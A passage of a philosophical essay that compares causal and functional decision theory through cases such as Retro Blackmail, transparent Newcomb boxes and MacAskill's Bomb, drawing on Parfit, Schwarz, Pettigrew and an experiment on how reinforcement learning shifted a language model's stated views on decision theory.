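FDT gives different advice about Retro Blackmail because it uses a wider notion of dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, because one would still be pink if the other were green. An accurate prediction is related to the agent's choice in the same way that the two calculators' answers are related.

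The two theories differ in what the agent varies when she compares her options:

- CDT: choose the act *a* that maximizes E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*).
- FDT: choose the act *a* that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)).

V is the utility of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed, P is her probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value and updates only what depends on it. A CDT agent uses it to set her physical act, while an FDT agent uses it to set the output of her decision function, so the output of anything else that computes that function changes too. When an FDT agent plays against her copy, she compares a world in which both cooperate with one in which both defect, and she cooperates. In Retro Blackmail, she treats the researcher's prediction as depending on her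 decision about the patch, so she would install the patch if she needed it.

The two formulas also treat the observation *x* differently. A CDT agent takes what she has seen as settled, while an FDT agent asks what her function should return when it receives *x*, and allows that a different answer might have prevented her from seeing *x* at all. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a blackmail case in which the agent must send $1,000 to stop the release of a secret that would cost her $1,000,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, agents who would refuse lose an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, while agents who would pay always lose $1,000. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even to an agent who has already received the blackmail letter and will lose $1,000,000 by refusing.

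By the standard of FDT, an agent in that position has no reason to switch to CDT, even for the day, because an algorithm that made such exceptions would attract more blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT is, "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems", meaning that an FDT agent would not want to replace it. In a fair problem, the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do and not on how she decides. If someone punished agents simply for using FDT, an FDT agent would have reason to change too.

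Yudkowsky and Soares do not prove this, but *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves similar results for *updateless decision theory* (UDT), a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what she would have wanted to commit to before she observed anything. The paper assumes that a policy's value depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good alternative that produces the same behaviour without self-modification. So a UDT agent who selects a whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify herself.

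They find this unsatisfying because an agent who settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self. They also prove a version of the result for agents who make each choice separately, but it needs strong assumptions. One is that the agent can estimate the value of her future choice as well as if she knew what it would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

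FDT also lacks a worked-out account of *logical counterfactuals*, claims about what would be true if a function had a different output. A function has only one possible output for a given input, so asking what would happen if it returned something else is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the difficulty by giving the agent the graph G. The graph is easy to draw for exact copies, but nobody has a general method for harder cases, such as deciding how far a researcher's rough mental model of an agent depends on the agent's decision function. They suggest that this may be the largest open problem for FDT. They also point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, so the task cannot be hopeless. CDT has an advantage for now because Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from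 observation and experiment.

### An agent who might be the prediction

A CDT agent may be able to take one box without rewriting herself. If the predictor works by simulating her, she may be unable to tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. Cooper and colleagues begin with an agent who thinks the two are equally likely. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's opaque box. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. This calculation assumes she cares what the real agent receives even if she is the simulation.

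The probability that the agent is a simulation is less obvious when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On tails he simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box, and on heads he fills it at random. He will be right 75% of the time. In advance, the expected value of one-boxing is $750,000 and that of two-boxing is $251,000. There are two versions of the agent on tails and one on heads, so one might give being the simulation a probability of one third. CDT then favours one-boxing by about $332,667. Some philosophers would instead keep the probability of tails at one half, which gives being the simulation a probability of one quarter and one-boxing an advantage of $249,250.

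Cooper and colleagues extend the first method to problems in which other parts of the world depend on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If the dependence is smooth, they can assign probabilities so that CDT always permits the policy that is best in advance. No reasonable assignment guarantees this in some problems where the dependence has sudden jumps. They also assume that, given everyone's policies, chance settles each act independently.

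CDT may permit worse policies too. Demski and colleagues describe a similar trap for the version of UDT that makes each choice separately. An agent chooses between a red and a green button on two occasions, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better by pressing red now. A CDT agent could get stuck pressing red in the same way.

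The approach also seems to work for Retro Blackmail. The system may be the researcher's simulation, in which case installing the patch would prevent the virus and save the real system at least $100 million. If it is the real system, the patch costs it at most $50 million. At even odds, it should install the patch.

But a researcher might predict the system's behavior without simulating it, by proving a theorem about its code, and it is hard to see how the system could suspect that it was a step in a proof. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything it expects to behave exactly as it does. If we reject that suggestion, their result applies only to a narrower class of predictors.

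### CDT in Parfit's classification

CDT can be directly collectively self-defeating when an agent plays against its copy. Both agents successfully follow the theory and get 1 each, but they would have got 2 each if neither had followed it. The case meets Parfit's condition that neither agent's choice influences the other's, if influence has to be causal. A defender of FDT would say that the choices are linked in another way that matters just as much.

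In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, CDT is only indirectly self-defeating. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) helps explain why by proving that CDT outperforms evidential decision theory if the agents' models are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition because the predictor also responds to the agent's disposition.

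Retro Blackmail also looks like indirect self-defeat, but it doesn't fit Parfit's comparison with the patient who refuses his doctor's advice. The system can install the patch, and it loses because it is the kind of system that won't. But CDT recommends declining the patch, so the system has followed the theory's advice. A causal decision theorist can still say that the advice was correct, because the researcher already had the code when the system chose, but she cannot blame the loss on a failure to follow CDT.

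CDT would be self-effacing only if everyone had to stop believing its account of what is rational in order to follow a better procedure. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes committing oneself to one-boxing as turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. Someone could do that and still believe CDT, as Kate still believes S while she overworks.

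This condition may not apply to a simple program. A program that calculates expected utilities and performs the highest-scoring act has no belief about whether that is the rational way to choose, so rewriting itself cannot remove one. A more elaborate program might store claims about rationality among its beliefs, but it could keep the claim that CDT is true even if its new code did not use that claim to choose acts.

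The condition is more substantive for language models, which use the same network to make choices and to discuss what is rational. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment that trained one such model, Kimi K2.6, in Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. The experimenters scored each answer by how it would fare against other answers the model had given to the same problem. This scoring holds the other answers fixed, much as a CDT agent does at time 3, so the training favoured defection.

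The model's stated opinions changed too. Before the training, it agreed in none of 20 trials that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times. It also became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Without this training, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT all 100 times.

The experimenters designed an artificial setting to make the effect easy to see, and it is unclear whether a model's answers express beliefs. They also pushed the model towards CDT, whereas a CDT agent that rewrote itself would move away from it. If the link also holds in that direction, a language model that gave itself a better procedure might stop endorsing CDT as a side effect. CDT could then be self-effacing for such models, even though it need not be for simpler programs.

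## Does the best design for an agent show which choices are rational?

A CDT agent would rewrite itself if it could, but that alone doesn't show that CDT is wrong about which acts are rational. Yudkowsky and Soares offer several further arguments, using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent now sees two full boxes. CDT and evidential decision theory recommend taking both, since the agent can see the million. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, just as it recommends paying the driver after reaching the city.

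### Three arguments from design to choice

Put as premises and conclusions, the main arguments are these:

- An agent who knew that she would face the transparent boxes would bind herself to take only one. If it is rational to precommit to an act, it is rational to act as though one had precommitted. So it is rational to take only one.
- The correct decision theory would endorse its own use. CDT advises agents to stop using it. So CDT is not the correct theory.
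- The correct theory is the one whose users get the most utility. In fair problems, users of FDT do at least as well as users of its rivals, and often better. So FDT is the best candidate.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the argument from utility gives the argument from precommitment its force. They also argue from the value of information, mainly against evidential decision theory, whose followers would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box is full.

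The premise about precommitment resembles Parfit's G2, the principle that an act is rational if it is rational to make oneself believe it is rational. G2 is broader, because it covers beliefs that are beneficial for any reason, such as a demon's reward. Precommitment helps in these cases because someone predicts the act. But My Slavery has this feature too. The slave would gladly have bound himself to ignore threats, since a master who foresaw this would have no reason to threaten him. If the premise is true, it was rational for him to ignore the mistaken threat over the coconut and be blown up, though Parfit thought this was irrational.

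Parfit would also reject the claim that the correct theory must endorse its own use, because he held that the aim of a theory is to be true, not to be believed. Some causal decision theorists, such as Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind her later self. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this, and reply partly by proposing to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory of action endorses.

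To support the argument from utility, they imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks from a beloved daughter in case she comes to believe the correct theory and does worse, and they find this too strange to accept. In Parfit's story about Satan, everyone has reason to hide the best theory in this way, but Parfit concluded that it would still be the best theory.

### CDT as a criterion and CDT as a procedure

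Part of the disagreement comes from using "causal decision theory" to name both a claim about which acts are rational and a procedure for choosing acts. Let R_CDT be the claim that an act is rational only if its causal effects have the highest expected utility, and let P_CDT be the procedure of always choosing such acts. Someone who accepts R_CDT need not want anyone to run P_CDT, because installing a procedure is also an act, and installing a different one often has better effects.

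Some defenders of CDT call R_CDT "self-effacing" for this reason. They use the term more loosely than Parfit does, since R_CDT may recommend running another procedure without recommending belief in another theory. They add that few philosophers reject utilitarianism merely because people who constantly calculate utility do less good.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) complains that Yudkowsky and Soares use "getting the most utility" in several senses. He thinks they usually mean that FDT is the best procedure for an agent to follow over her lifetime, and that they then judge each act by whether it conforms to that procedure. CDT judges acts directly, so he finds it odd to treat the two theories as rivals.

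One can also put the dispute as a conflict between two principles:

- *No Self-Effacement*: the correct criterion of rational choice does not recommend following a procedure that violates it.
- *Don't Make Things Worse*: it is never rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse.

Both principles are attractive, but the transparent boxes make it hard to keep both. Once the agent sees the million, leaving the $1,000 definitely makes her poorer, so Don't Make Things Worse forbids it. But agents who obey that principle seldom see the million, so any criterion that includes the principle and also judges procedures by their results will recommend a procedure that violates it. A defender of CDT can give up No Self-Effacement, but has little support for doing so beyond the intuition that it matters less.

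Defenders of FDT reply that a general policy of obeying Don't Make Things Worse leads to worse outcomes. They add that CDT plus Son-of-CDT has two drawbacks. Son-of-CDT leaves the $1,000 behind when the prediction comes after the rewriting, so it loses the feature that made CDT appealing, and it still does badly against predictors who made their predictions before the rewriting. Since FDT is simpler and does better against those predictors, they see no reason not to switch to it completely.

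This is a reasonable complaint about a procedure, but R_CDT does not imply that the best procedure will be elegant. Losses to early predictors also do not count against Son-of-CDT by causal standards, because nothing the agent could do at the time of the rewriting would have prevented them.

### When the predictor makes a mistake

The drawback of a good policy is clearest when the prediction turns out to be wrong. In MacAskill's case, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody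 will predict her behaviour again.

FDT recommends taking Left, because agents who would take Left almost always find it empty and save $100. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this constraint, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff.

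The blackmail case from the previous section, which Yudkowsky and Soares call Mechanical Blackmail, has the same structure, because the blackmailer sends the letter only if he predicts that the agent will pay.

| | Bomb | Mechanical Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of the costly error** | 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.09% |
| **What CDT recommends** | Take Right and lose $100 | Pay $1,000 |
| **What FDT recommends** | Take Left | Refuse to pay |
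| **Average loss for those who would follow FDT** | 10⁻²⁴ × the badness of burning to death | 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 |
| **Their loss once the error has happened** | Death by burning | $1,000,000 |

By this arithmetic, FDT favours Left as long as burning to death is less bad than losing 10²⁶ dollars. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing and paying both cost $1,000 on average when the error rate is 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an FDT agent would pay if the rate were 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%, since refusers lose an average of only $110 at 0.011% and $1,100 at 0.11%.

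A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the predictor was testing what the agent does when Left is safe. The agent can then plan to take Left when it is safe and Right when it is not, and FDT would agree with CDT. The two theories conflict only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

Abram Demski, who worked on the UDT results described earlier, defends taking Left even then. He says that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some process that puts agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across all the situations that process can produce. Given the probabilities that define Bomb, taking Left is an extremely good bet that happened to lose.

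MacAskill objects that this standard ignores what people learn. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. On his reading, the standard implies that she should still choose avocado, because it was better by her earlier beliefs. Demski replies that the best plan by her earlier beliefs was to choose whichever she turned out to like. This answers the objection in the sandwich case, where planning ahead and using new information lead to the same choice. In Bomb they lead to different choices, and MacAskill can still say that the agent should act on the new information.

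Parfit's verdict on the man with the coconut supports MacAskill's side. That man too had a disposition that was very likely to serve him well and met the rare case in which acting on it was fatal.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives an example with even more lopsided stakes. Someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and is certain that nothing similar will ever happen to him again. FDT recommends refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. But Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

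### Which theory does best?

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather compare results than trade intuitions, but which agents do better depends on which ones are compared. Suppose that a million agents would refuse to pay the mechanical blackmailer and another million would pay. About 900 of the refusers get a letter, but refusers as a whole still lose less on average than payers. Among only the agents who get a letter, refusers lose $1,000,000 each and payers lose $1,000.

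Both results are correct. The comparison of everyone includes the benefit of FDT keeping its users out of trouble, while the comparison of letter-holders measures only how well they deal with trouble they are already in. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about, but he admits he cannot prove that this is the better test.

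He also describes a problem in which FDT seems to do worse over a whole lifetime. A man who would be miserable with children is deciding whether to have them. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children. A man who had the same father but followed CDT himself would remain childless and be much happier. Yudkowsky and Soares might call the problem unfair because the outcome depends on someone else's decision, but the same is true of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, which they count in favour of FDT.

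Another defence of CDT is that the predictors in these stories reward irrationality. If the reward is large enough, it can be rational to turn oneself into almost any kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Its users would do very well if a predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else, but nobody would conclude that the theory is correct.

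They reply that such a predictor responds to how agents decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what agents will do. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons. They also point out that alphabetical decision theory does badly in most other problems, so we already have grounds for treating its success as a fluke. Calling FDT's success in Newcomb's problem a fluke assumes that taking one box is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

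This separates Newcomb's problem from simple bribery, but the argument still needs a definition of fairness, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not have a precise one. They imagine someone who has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses, while other agents may win. They think it would be fairer to test each agent against a copy of itself, but they know of no general method for converting problems this way.

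Schwarz doubts that any neutral definition will help them. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. A defender of evidential decision theory will use a third notion of dependence, under which her own theory often does best.

### Judging each theory by its own standard

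*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains that decision theories are hard to compare because any comparison already relies on one. A decision theory is an account of which means to our ends are rational, so it seems natural to judge a theory by how well it serves those ends. But a theory may do well in some possible situations and badly in others, and we need a decision theory to weigh these results against each other.

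Pettigrew proposes judging each theory by its own standard. A theory is *self-recommending* if it counts itself among the permissible options when choosing which decision theory to use. Otherwise it is *self-undermining*.

He argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. If one were, everything it implied about what is permissible would be true, including that it is impermissible to use it. But how could it be impermissible to use a theory that is always right about what is permissible? Passing the test shows much less, because a theory that permits everything permits its own use. Ordinary expected utility theory passes, and so does maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Maximin passes because every theory has the same worst case, a problem in which all the options are as bad as possible.

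Pettigrew derives his results in a setting where the state of the world is independent of the agent's options. This excludes Newcomb's predictor, so his argument may not refute R_CDT, although it appears to. When predictors respond to an agent's way of choosing, the theory the agent uses affects which problems she faces as well as which acts she performs. A theory could then be right about every act and still leave the agent who uses it worse off, as Parfit thought S might.

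CDT can also fail to recommend itself when there are no predictors. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, and finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10. Accepting any single piece makes no difference to whether she accepts infinitely many, so CDT recommends accepting each one, which leaves her with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after a hundred pieces, she would have had almost 1.

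Arntzenius and his colleagues blame Eve's loss on her inability to bind herself to stop, not on the theory. Meacham calls the underlying idea the *Binding Principle*, on which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The principle would excuse both Eve's loss and evidential decision theory's failure to recommend itself when the boxes are transparent.

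Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem, with more options. The fact that an agent would have been all right if she could bind herself does not excuse bad advice when she cannot. It would if no rule could help such agents, but some rules can. On his *cohesive decision theory*, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do, judged by her initial beliefs and desires. Eve may then stop at the hundredth piece, even though nothing forces her to.

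Why should initial beliefs matter to someone who has since learned more? Meacham answers that we are justified in accepting a version of cohesive decision theory to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. But in cases like Bomb, the evidential version of his theory would apparently recommend taking Left. People who find that absurd have the same kind of reason to reject the theory that Meacham has for accepting it.

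### What to build and what to choose

A designer decides what kind of agent will exist, which can affect how others treat it, while a chooser is already some kind of agent and, in Bomb, also knows what the predictor has done. MacAskill proposes to handle both the designer's question and the chooser's with *global* CDT, which evaluates acts, characters, rules and anything else by their causal effects. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the right act may be to defect, even though it is better to be a cooperative person if others can recognize such people or will meet them again. He says this does not make any one thing both rational and irrational, because the disposition to cooperate is rational and the act of cooperating is not. Parfit said much the same about Kate.

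Global CDT does not give defenders of FDT everything they want. It still recommends declining the patch in Retro Blackmail.

The designer's question is also harder than it looks. Schwarz points out that an engineer can change what an agent wants instead of how it decides. A CDT agent who minds her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will stay silent, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay blackmail. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises in a world like ours. He allows that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives with FDT. MacAskill expects the best procedure to be much messier than any standard theory, and to depend on the agent's surroundings and computing power.

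Designers who accept different theories may disagree about the best design for the same agent in the same surroundings. A designer who accepts CDT will treat predictions that others have already made as fixed, but one who accepts FDT may not. Most of them could agree not to build an AI system that runs P_CDT, but they would disagree about how an AI system should respond to Retro Blackmail. Appealing to the best design cannot settle which theory is correct if designers who accept different theories disagree about which design is best.

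Defenders of FDT also have an argument that does not rely on claims about design. An agent playing against an exact copy can reason, at the moment of choice, that they will both choose alike, and cooperate for that reason. This argument is about the agent's choice itself, and it is equally good before and after the copying.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond exact copies. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. Suppose, for example, that a foreign calculator prints a minus sign exactly where ours would not. It may be computing something different, or its makers may use the sign to mark positive numbers. He also describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. This predictor does not model anyone's reasoning, so FDT would presumably recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does.

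The direct argument is weakest in Bomb. The agent cannot hope that her reasoning will match the predictor's simulation, because if she takes Left, the two have already failed to match. FDT can still recommend Left on the ground that it was good to be disposed to take it, but Parfit rejected this kind of inference from dispositions to acts.
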